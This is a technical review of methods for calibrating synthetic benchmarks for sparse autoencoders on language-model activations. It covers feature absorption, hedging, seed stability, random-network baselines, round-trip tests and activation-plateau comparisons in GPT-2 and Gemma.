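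Block counts don't measure how often two latents fire on the same token. A latent for opening brackets and one for closing brackets might both fire in nearly every block of code but never on the same token. A generator that produces one activation at a time needs the token-level figure. Li and colleagues also ignored any firing with a coefficient of 1 or less, which is reasonable for finding topics but leaves out weak firings. A low-rank fit is another remedy, since it pools evidence across many pairs, but it smooths away any relationship its few factors can't express.

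### Absorption reverses the sign

More text would not correct errors in the firing record. The most serious is feature absorption, in which a latent for a specific feature fires in place of the latent for a more general one.

Suppose a parent feature fires on 10% of tokens and its child fires on 2%, only when the parent does. Their directions are perpendicular and both magnitudes are 1. When the child is present, an accurate SAE uses two latents, for an L1 penalty of 2. The SAE could instead point the child's latent halfway between the two directions and turn the parent's latent off on those tokens. The reconstruction would still be perfect, but the penalty would fall to 1.41 and only one latent would be active.

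| | No absorption | Half the child's firings | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent fires on | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Child latent fires on | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Both fire on | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Phi | +0.43 | +0.20 | −0.04 |

The true correlation is +0.43, the highest possible value for these two frequencies. After full absorption, the measured correlation is −0.04. This is close to zero, but it is the lowest possible value for frequencies of 8% and 2%, so a copula fitted to it would treat the parent and child as almost perfect opposites.

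A generator built from these codes and decoder columns would produce the same activations as one built from the true features, but its labels would mark the parent as inactive whenever the child fires. The test would then score an SAE with the same absorption as fully correct, but count a false positive against an SAE that correctly fired both latents.

*A Is for Absorption* demonstrated the effect with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one firing on 25% of samples and the others on 5% each. When all four fired independently, an L1 SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features could fire only when the common one did, the common feature's latent stopped firing on those samples, and the rarer feature's latent represented both features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

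The same thing happens in language models. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent that responds to tokens starting with S does not fire on "short", but a latent for the word "short" does. That latent fires about five times as strongly as the S latent usually does, and its decoder column contains a small component of the S direction. Removing that component largely removed the latent's effect on the model's spelling of the word. Every SAE tested showed absorption, and wider and sparser ones showed more. The measure used probably understates how much absorption occurs, since it ignores cases where the general latent fires weakly or where several specific latents together fire in its place.

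Clarke, in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, found clusters of latents in GPT-2 small that fire together and jointly describe something, such as a position in a web address. The clusters became smaller and rarer as the SAEs got wider. Absorption probably contributes to this decline. *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* reports that latents co-occur more than chance even in large SAEs, and suggests that the decline comes from features splitting into narrower latents. The model's features don't depend on the SAE's width, yet a generator calibrated on a wide SAE would have weaker correlations than one calibrated on a narrow SAE of the same layer. Some latents that fire together may not represent separate features, since *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found single labelled concepts spread over many latents.

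A latent's magnitude can also depend on which other latents fire with it. In a comment on *Broken Latents*, Clarke described a parent latent with a child latent for each day of the week; when parent and child fired together, each had roughly half its usual strength. Drawing each magnitude separately would miss this.

### Hedging turns correlations into directions

Absorption requires a separate latent for each feature. The merging that Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging happens when the SAE has room for only one. To study hedging, they trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with magnitude 1. The first feature fired on 25% of samples, and they varied how the second depended on it.

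A short calculation predicts most of what they found. Suppose the latent fires exactly when feature 1 does. The decoder column that minimises the squared error is the average activation when the latent is on minus the average when it is off:

$$d_1 + \big[P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\big]\, d_2$$

| Relationship | P(2 given 1) | P(2 without 1) | Predicted share of $d_2$ | What the SAE learned |
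|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 only |
| Child of feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Positive mix |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Positive mix, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative mix |

In the parent–child case, the latent's similarity to feature 2 was about a quarter of its similarity to feature 1, slightly more than the predicted fifth. The predicted ratio is 0.24 if the encoder tilts along with the decoder, as it did in the experiment. A stronger L1 penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, a tilted latent also fires when feature 2 appears alone, which increases the penalty. With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly.

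In a calibration based on the single-latent SAE, the firing record would not show the correlation, because feature 2 has no latent. The correlation would appear only as a tilt in a decoder column.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it, alongside a copy without the additions. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder columns should lose some of the directions that the new latents take over. On Gemma-2-2b, this loss was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below, and it never reached zero, even at 65,536. In one example, a new latent for CSS stylesheets removed a component from an existing latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to stylesheets.

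Changing the width cannot remove both errors, because hedging is worse in narrow SAEs and absorption is worse in wide ones. A Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption, but its first few latents show hedging like that of a very narrow SAE.

Too low an L0 has a similar effect even when there are enough latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted five perpendicular features, with two active on average and the first positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training added a component of the first feature to the latents for the other four. With negative correlations, the component was negative. In a larger test with a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions under the same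 limit. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

### The effect of a fixed budget

TopK SAEs impose a dependence of their own. Exactly k latents are active on every token, so the number of active latents has no variance, and the covariances must cancel the individual variances:

$$\sum_{i \ne j} \operatorname{Cov}(z_i, z_j) = -\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

The TopK autoencoder records exactly 34 active latents for every token, whether the token is a comma or part of a dense line of code. If all 16,384 latents fired equally often, this constraint would make the average correlation between pairs only −0.00006, too small to notice in any one pair. But together these correlations remove all variation in the number of active latents. If 34 rare features were active on average and fired independently, the number per token would have a standard deviation of nearly 6, and positive correlations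 would make it larger.

Bolik and colleagues point out that if "yellow shovel" activates latents for yellow, a TopK SAE must switch off an equal number of the latents it used for "shovel". This probably affects mostly features whose magnitudes are near the cut-off, so weak features will appear to fire less often when strong ones are active. The constraint is much looser for BatchTopK SAEs.

### What decoder columns bring with them

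Copying decoder columns into a generator also copies every distortion from hedging and absorption into the generator's ground-truth directions. In the absorption example, the child's column has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's, although the features' real directions are perpendicular. Hedging has a smaller effect. For example, if two latents both pick up a component of 0.3 from a third feature, their cosine similarity is 0.08. A test SAE that mixes features in the same way would match the generator's directions and get a perfect MCC.

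Copying only the similarities between decoder columns, and generating new directions to match them, reproduces the same errors. The similarities also depend on training choices. In *Sparse but Wrong*, the average absolute similarity between decoder columns was lowest at the true L0 and rose on either side of it. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trained an SAE with a direct penalty on overlap between columns, so low overlap in that SAE is partly a result of the penalty.

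In Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2b, Michaud and colleagues found that decoder columns were usually much more similar to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be. Very close neighbours were uncommon, though some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. Bolik and colleagues' filter for copied directions would exclude such pairs.

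An average over all pairs can hide this structure. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports average similarities of 0.0007 and 0.0014 among randomly chosen decoder columns in two layers, but much higher similarities among latents for informal language. Positive and negative similarities cancel when averaged, so a value near zero mainly means that the columns have no common direction.

Li and colleagues found that latents that fire together also tend to point in similar directions. They grouped latents once by co-firing and once by direction, and the two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did after shuffling. Chance can't explain this, but the SAE could, because hedging would also give correlated features similar decoder columns. SynthSAEBench has no such link, since it chooses directions without regard to which features fire together. If the link is real, the benchmark omits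 something that probably makes features harder to separate.

### How crowded the directions are

Many researchers would rather match a single measure of crowding than copy any directions. The benchmark's measure, the average largest similarity between a feature and any other, is

$$\rho_{\text{mm}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \ne i} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

For random directions in $D$ dimensions, a single similarity is roughly bell-shaped with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{D}$. The largest of $N$ such values is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations from zero, which gives the usual approximation $\sqrt{2\ln N / D}$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso print $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$ in their benchmark paper, without the 2. For SynthSAEBench-16k, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the versions compare as follows:

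| | Mean largest similarity |
|---|---|
| Printed approximation, $\sqrt{\ln N/D}$ | 0.11 |
| Usual approximation, $\sqrt{2\ln N/D}$ | 0.16 |
| Reported for the benchmark | 0.15 |

The reported value is right. The paper also gives an exact distribution for random directions, and its average is about 0.15. The error in the printed shortcut matters only to someone who uses it to set up a new generator. They would choose about half as many dimensions as they needed for a target of 0.15, and the directions would be too crowded.

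Under the usual approximation, multiplying the number of features by 100 would raise the benchmark's value only from about 0.16 to 0.19, while multiplying the number of dimensions by 100 would lower it to 0.016.

The measure is less useful when a researcher takes it from a reference SAE, because $N$ is then the number of latents, which the trainer chose. Random columns for 16,384 latents in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions would already give about 0.09, so only the excess could reflect the model or the training. The average is also insensitive to tight clusters. If 100 of those latents had a near-duplicate with a similarity of 0.97, they would raise the average by only about 0.005, and a generator matched to it with random directions would contain no near-duplicates.

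## Checking whether the statistics come from the model or from the autoencoder

A frequency curve or a correlation measured with an SAE might describe the language model or only the SAE. Researchers can investigate this in three ways. The easiest is to use a different reference SAE and see which statistics change. The second is to train the same kind of SAE on an untrained network. The third, which takes the most work, is to build synthetic data with known statistics, train an SAE on it, and measure the statistics again.

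### Changing the reference SAE

The smallest possible change is to the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with different seeds on one feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder columns. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia block, and about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

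Two SAEs with few latents in common need not be a problem for calibration, because a generator usually needs only the distribution of frequencies or magnitudes, and those distributions could still be identical. So the researcher should compare whole distributions across seeds. A statistic passes if it varies no more between seeds than between two samples of text measured with one SAE. If the slope of the frequency curve moves from −0.6 to −0.8 with a new seed, but only by 0.02 with new text, it fails because it depends heavily on the SAE's starting weights.

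Latents that change with the seed tend to fire less often than stable ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and fewer of them had large magnitudes. They therefore account for only about 5% of all firings, but the rare end of the frequency curve might change a lot with the seed. Leaving them out of the calibration would also skew the frequencies toward common latents, because it removes mostly rare ones.

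Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest latents were the least likely to be shared, but that many latents unique to one SAE fired more often than those shared by all nine. The two groups of researchers used different models and different kinds of layer, so the relationship between frequency and stability probably isn't universal.

Changing the SAE version has a large effect on stability, as these results from Gerasimov and colleagues for the same GPT-2 layer show:

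| SAE version | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

This may explain why earlier work was more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with high overlap used smaller SAEs with ReLU instead of TopK.

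L1 SAEs agree with one another best, but they also shrink every magnitude. A researcher who changed only the seed would get the same shrunken magnitudes each time and might mistake them for a property of the model. Comparing L1 and JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer would reveal the problem, because the two treat magnitudes differently.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic about what agreement between seeds can show. They computed the MCC between two SAEs, rather than between an SAE and the planted features, and got about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. This need not contradict the 42%, because the average similarity can be 0.80 even if only a modest share of latents are above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. They also planted 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs reached an MCC of 0.97 with the planted features and L1 SAEs reached 0.63,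 and for both types the agreement between seeds ended up close to the agreement with the planted features. But two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions would already score roughly 0.6, so the L1 SAEs had learned very little. On GPT-2, L1 SAEs are instead more stable than TopK SAEs. Agreement between seeds may be a good stand-in for recovery when the data meet the conditions for a unique answer, but real activations may not meet them.

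The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations with references trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, while reconstruction was already close to the reference. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the latents have stabilized. Two of the three matched pairs printed in the paper have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had the same starting weights. With different seeds, the agreement would probably be lower.

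In their L1 results, the training data directly affected a calibration statistic. With the same penalty and 16,384 latents, L0 was 1,400 after 5 million tokens and 1,290 after 500 million, so the shorter training run gives frequencies about 9% higher than the longer one. The choice of tokens had a similar effect. At 50 million tokens, L0 was 1,347 when tokens were selected at random and 1,204 when the selection favoured unusual activations.

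Width has no consistent effect on stability. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that quadrupling the width cut the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M. Released SAEs make it easy to compare widths and L0 settings, but not always seeds; according to Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

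### Training the SAE on a random network

If a statistic survives these changes, it could still come from something all SAEs do to any data. The next check is to train the reference SAE on a null model, a network without the structure the researcher hopes to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of the models:

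| Version | Weights | Input vectors for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
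| Control | Trained | New Gaussian noise at every occurrence |

In the control, the word "dog" has a different input vector each time it appears, so the network's input contains no information about which word appeared.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on these networks, mostly on 100 million tokens, with 32 latents active at a time and 64 latents in total for every activation dimension. For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a text were where the latent fired. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On the smallest models, the random versions did relatively badly. Reconstruction scores for trained and random networks were also much closer to each other than to the control's. Repeating some of the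 experiments with a billion tokens gave similar results.

A different measure did separate them. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the examples on which it fired most strongly and calculated the entropy of its activation over tokens:

$$H_i = -\sum_v \pi_i(v)\,\ln \pi_i(v)$$

Here $\pi_i(v)$ is the share of latent $i$'s total activation that falls on token $v$. A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over ten tokens has an entropy of 2.3. In trained models the entropy rose from early to late layers. In the random models it stayed low, because most latents responded to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". The control had high entropy throughout. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

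Heap and colleagues tested interpretability scores and did not compare frequency curves. The average frequency would be identical across their SAEs, which all have the same k and width. Their results suggest that an SAE on a random network would have a long tail of frequencies, because a latent tied to one token fires about as often as that token occurs, and word counts have a long tail. If so, finding a long tail with an SAE on a trained model would be poor evidence that the model's learned features have one.

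When every token has 32 active latents, the sum of their outputs gives the average magnitude. In the larger models, the re-randomised networks came closer to the trained network's sum than the step-0 network did. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because re-randomising preserved the scale of the weights. If so, average magnitude depends more on the size of a network's weights than on its features.

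None of this means that the SAE invented the statistics. Text is already sparse, and a random network may pass this structure on. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions and $z$ lists the magnitudes. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The same features are active on the same tokens, so their frequencies and correlations are unchanged. Their directions become $Wd_i$, and their magnitudes scale with the length of $Wd_i$. An SAE that recovered these features from a random network would be measuring real structure in the network's activations.

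Random networks may also make data appear sparser. Heap and colleagues planted 512 features in 256 dimensions and compared the data with Gaussian noise. At the same explained variance, an SAE could describe the planted data much more sparsely than the noise. The difference was much smaller after both datasets had passed through a random two-layer network. Heap and colleagues leave open whether their main result is explained by sparsity that the network preserves or sparsity that it adds.

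If the frequency curve is the same for trained and random networks, the researcher can't attribute it to training, although it may still be a realistic setting for a generator. If the control gives the same curve too, the text can't be the cause, and the most likely cause is the SAE or the network's architecture. A statistic passes the check convincingly only if its value for the trained network differs from its values for the random network and the control by more than the variation between seeds.

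Stability across seeds passed a test of this kind. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, and the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though many latents still had accurate descriptions. This counts slightly against the idea that random networks simply pass on the structure of text, because one would then expect the latents for common words to reappear with every seed.

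### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues put the randomness in the SAE instead of the language model. One of their baselines fixes the decoder columns at random directions, and another fixes the encoder weights. In a third, called soft-frozen, the decoder columns can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. They trained each baseline on 500 million tokens, with the same data order and settings as a normal SAE. These are the scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

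| SAE | Explained variance | Classifying text with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. They made 30 comparisons for each score, across two SAE versions and three layers from two language models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for classification and 20 for causal editing, though often by a small margin.

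The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests, because the SAE could still have learned quite a lot. A column with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction $u$ can equal $0.8u + 0.6v$ for any direction $v$ perpendicular to $u$. If $v$ is a true feature, the column has a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31. With that stricter limit, the SAE still scored 0.64 for classification and 0.68 for causal editing, which supports the original argument better than the headline result does.

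The fully frozen decoder is the most useful of the three baselines for calibration. Its directions are random, so any statistic it shares with the trained SAE does not depend on finding the right directions. If both give the same frequency curve, the curve is not evidence about the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues report that at most 1% of latents were dead in any baseline, but they do not compare frequencies or magnitudes. Their advice to use several seeds and judge each score separately also applies here, since an SAE's frequencies could fail this check while its correlations pass.

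### The round-trip test

The earlier checks show whether a statistic depends on the SAE, but not how far it is from the truth. A round-trip test measures the error directly, on data where the truth is known:

1. Choose the number of features and their directions, frequencies, magnitudes and correlations, and generate activations from them.
2. Train an SAE of the same version and width as the reference SAE, with the same sparsity setting and number of tokens.
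3. Measure its latents with the code used on the real model.
4. Match latents to features and compare the measured values with the planted ones. Compare the overall distributions too, since a real model provides nothing else.
5. Repeat with other seeds and other planted values.

For frequencies, precision and recall already contain the answer. If a latent has precision $P$ and recall $R$ for a feature with frequency $p$, its measured frequency is

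$$\hat p = p\,\frac{R}{P}$$

A latent with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 fires 62.5% as often as its feature. If precision and recall are both 0.6, the latent fires as often as the feature, even though 40% of its firings happen when the feature is absent. A correct frequency therefore doesn't show that the latent fires at the right times, and correlations computed from its firings would probably be less accurate.

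In this example, two features have perpendicular directions. Each fires on 10% of samples, they fire together on 5%, and their magnitudes are independent and exponential with mean 1. We assume that the SAE finds both directions and errs only in the magnitudes. As before, an L1 SAE with $\lambda = 1$ and a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.5 both set magnitudes below 0.5 to zero, and the L1 SAE also subtracts 0.5 from the rest. The researcher measures the statistics with one of these SAEs, plants them in synthetic data as if they were true, and trains a second SAE of the same kind with the same penalty or threshold.

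| | Truth | L1, first SAE | L1, second SAE | JumpReLU, first SAE | JumpReLU, second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 10% | 6.1% | 3.7% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Average magnitude | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Phi | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The L1 SAE fails this check because the researcher planted a frequency of 6.1% and got back 3.7%. The 6.1% measured on the original data was therefore probably too low as well. If each pass keeps 61% of the firings, dividing 6.1% by 0.61 recovers the true 10%.

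The JumpReLU SAE passes perfectly, with exactly the same error in frequency and correlation. Its first pass removed every magnitude below 0.5, so the second had nothing left to remove. A round trip can detect an error that grows with each pass, but not one that is complete after the first. Full absorption is also complete after one pass, because the generator then plants two features that never fire together, and nothing causes the next SAE to change them.

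Agreement is still necessary, because if an SAE cannot recover the frequencies that a researcher planted, there is little reason to trust those measured with it on similar real data. But some agreement is automatic. In a TopK SAE, k fixes the L0, so with k = 34 the measured L0 will match a planted value of 34 regardless of how well the SAE recovers the features.

Starting from many different truths is more informative, including some with weak firings, parent and child features, or more features than the SAE has latents. The researcher then keeps every truth that leads to the statistics measured on the real model. In the JumpReLU example, this would keep both the original 10% with many weak firings and the planted 6.1% with none. If the test SAE that wins depends on which of the remaining truths is used, the calibration has not determined the winner, and the researcher should run the benchmark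 on all of them.

Published tests rarely complete the round trip. Song and colleagues compare only directions, as do Heap and colleagues, whose L1 SAEs recovered planted directions almost perfectly within a middle range of penalties. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso come closer, because one could calculate the frequency errors from their precision and recall for each latent. But they do not score the recovered magnitudes or correlations, and they choose each SAE's L0 themselves.

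Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 planted features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the SAEs and matched the planted directions poorly, although the space they spanned was much more similar between seeds than expected by chance. A different set of 20 directions in that plane might well have led to similar SAEs, so it would be unsafe to plant the individual directions and frequencies measured there in a generator.

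## Comparing synthetic activations with real ones

A generator can pass checks on individual statistics and still produce activations unlike the real model's. To compare the activations as a whole, researchers have inserted synthetic ones into the language model to see whether its later layers respond as they do to real ones. They have also trained separate SAEs on synthetic and real activations to see whether the SAEs behave alike.

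Inserting synthetic activations into a model makes sense only if the generator's directions come from that model. SynthSAEBench uses random directions, so inserting its activations would probably produce nonsense even in Pythia-160m, whose activation lengths it imitates. More realistic feature frequencies and correlations probably wouldn't help.

### Activation plateaus and sensitive directions

*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reports two patterns in GPT-2 small that the insertion tests rely on. Heimersheim and Mendel took the activation for the last token of a ten-token text, at an early layer, and moved it step by step in some direction while tracking the model's output. Small movements away from a real activation had little effect, and they called this flat region an activation plateau. In their example, the predictions barely changed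 until the activation had rotated by about 40 degrees. Random points from a normal distribution had no such plateau. The output also changed sooner when they moved a real activation towards another real one than towards a random point, so the model seemed more sensitive to some directions than to others.

They suggested error correction as the cause. In theory, a network that computes with features in superposition has to suppress interference before it builds up across layers. Small disturbances would then fade, while a large enough push along a feature would get through. A commenter replied that simpler assumptions, without superposition, would predict the same results. For checking a generator, the cause matters less than whether its synthetic activations show the same patterns.

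Plateaus depend on the model and the layer. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that plateaus emerge during training and become more distinct with further training or in larger models. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, traced them to the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large. Holding those blocks' outputs constant eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant changed little. Plateaus became flatter with every layer between the perturbation and the measurement, and some pairs of texts showed none. A fair comparison therefore uses the same layer for real and synthetic activations, and many examples of each.

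### Targets made from SAE latents

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, asked whether a real activation is just a "bag of SAE latents", which any suitable set of latents could imitate. They worked at layer 1 of GPT-2 small, on the last token of ten-token texts. They moved real activations towards a target in 100 steps of length 0.5 and measured how far the activation after the final layer had shifted. They recorded the step at which this shift grew fastest, and ran 1,000 such perturbations for each type of target:

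| Target | How they made it | Average step | KS distance from real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Take the activation from another text | 41.1 | 0 |
| Random | Draw from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations | 52.5 | 0.45 |
| Frequency-matched latents | Swap each active latent of the starting activation for one of the ten closest in firing frequency | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Structured latents | Match the frequency of the strongest latent, and cosine similarities for all of them | 43.5 | 0.11 |

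The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. With 1,000 perturbations of each type, chance would produce a gap above 0.06 about 5% of the time, so even the structured targets differed from real ones.

Both kinds of latent-based target kept the magnitudes of the original latents. To build a structured target, the researchers listed 100 latents about as frequent as the strongest one in the starting activation, and chose the one whose cosine similarity to that strongest latent was closest to 0.42, the average similarity between two real activations. They then replaced each remaining latent with one that was as similar to the new strongest latent as the original was to the old one. They concluded that the relationships between latents matter, and that real activations are not simple bags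 of latents.

Their appendix makes the role of cosine similarity less clear. With steps of fixed length, a distant target takes longer to have an effect, whatever it is made of. The researchers therefore repeated the test with steps that each covered 1% of the way to the target:

| Target | KS distance, fixed steps | KS distance, relative steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Latents chosen at random | 0.39 | 0.19 |
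| Frequency-matched latents | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Structured latents | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Structured latents, without the 0.42 rule | 0.31 | 0.17 |

Without the 0.42 rule, the structured targets did no better than frequency-matched ones on fixed steps. The strongest latent accounts for about half of an activation's total latent activity, so the rule largely determines how far the target is from the starting point. Most of the improvement from 0.28 to 0.11 therefore seems to come from putting the target at a realistic distance. On relative steps, latents chosen at random came closer to real behaviour than frequency-matched ones, contrary to the appendix's text. All the latent-based targets did much better than random points.

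Another problem is that moving an activation towards a target also moves it away from its starting point, which has a large effect of its own. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) pointed this out and instead moved activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small along the difference between two other real activations, or between two random points with the same covariance as real activations. Both kinds of direction had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since said that he is less confident in the original result about sensitive directions. Giglemiani and colleagues always moved activations towards the target, so their distances are weak evidence about individual feature directions. The distances still show that GPT-2 responds differently to real and synthetic targets when both are treated the same way.

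### Missing plateaus and accurate copies

To test for plateaus, Giglemiani and colleagues moved synthetic activations towards random points and recorded how far each had gone when the final-layer shift passed 20. Real activations could be moved the furthest before reaching that threshold, and frequency-matched ones the shortest distance. Structured activations could be moved only about as far as random points drawn from a normal distribution, although matching similarities had brought the targets much closer to real behaviour in the other test.

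The synthetic activations lacked the right combination of latents and magnitudes. The SAE's directions probably did not cause the mismatch. When the researchers passed real activations through the SAE and used the reconstructions as targets, the KS distance was only 0.02 on fixed steps and 0.11 on relative steps, and the reconstructions also had plateaus. Giglemiani and colleagues did not try to reproduce which latents fire together, and they note that even the structured activations did not closely match the similarities found in real ones.

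Their measurements also suggest that SynthSAEBench may spread activity too evenly across features. In a typical GPT-2 activation, about 21 latents were active, with the strongest supplying 49% of the total activity and the next about 10%. In SynthSAEBench, about 34 features fire with fairly similar magnitudes, so the strongest probably supplies around 5%. The comparison is rough because the GPT-2 figures come from an SAE on an early layer. Part of the strongest latent's activity may also be a component that most activations share, which a generator could reproduce with a larger offset.

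A generator that replays an SAE's recorded codes would reproduce these combinations and should do well on both tests, because its outputs are near-copies of real activations. They would still lack the SAE's reconstruction error, which contains structure that the model needs. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, replaced activations in Llama 8B with SAE reconstructions, which raised the model's prediction loss by 0.198. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that part of an SAE's error is predictable, and that removing the error from the activations passed between layers severely disrupts a model.

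A more serious problem with replayed codes is that their labels can be wrong even when the activations are right, as in the earlier absorption example. No comparison of activations can detect this error, including inserting them into a language model. Insertion can therefore reveal that a generator's activations are unrealistic, but it cannot verify the labels used to score a test SAE.

### Later tests of distributions and directions

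Luo and colleagues used a diffusion model instead of sparse codes. The model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, was trained on a billion activations. For Llama 1B, they compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones by Fréchet distance, where lower is better. The best version scored 0.53, compared with 1.99 for SAE reconstructions and 0.22 between two sets of real activations.

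This is a lenient test, because the usual form of the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. Giglemiani and colleagues' random points match real activations on both, so they would score almost perfectly, even though GPT-2's response to them was the least like its response to real activations. Luo and colleagues also mixed real Llama 8B activations with an equal share of noise and used the diffusion model to restore them. The restored activations raised the prediction loss by only 0.051, but the model had real activations to start from. A diffusion model cannot replace a generator for scoring SAEs, because its samples contain no planted features, but it could provide a standard for judging how realistic a generator's activations are.

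Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, returned to plateaus to test single directions. They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B without changing their length, and recorded how far they could go before a late layer changed by a set amount. They did this for pairs of directions and for mixtures of each pair, and fitted the curve

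$$\left(\frac{u_1}{s_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{u_2}{s_2}\right)^p = 1$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the movements needed along each direction alone, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the components of the movement needed along a mixture. The two directions are no more special than their mixtures when $p$ is 2, but a mixture needs a larger movement when $p$ is higher. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the movement grows by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$, an increase of about 5% when $p$ is 2.3.

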